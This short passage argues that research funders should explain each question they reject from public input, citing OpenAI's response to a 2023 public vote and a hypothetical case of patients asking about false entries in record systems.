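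Funders should give a reason for each question they reject. OpenAI's response to the 2023 public vote mostly described work it was already doing, which made it hard to see what it had turned down. A funder could, for example, tell patients that it will not pay for research on false entries because it cannot give researchers access to the record systems, and name an organisation that can. The patients could then take the question to that organisation, or tell the funder that it has misunderstood what they asked.
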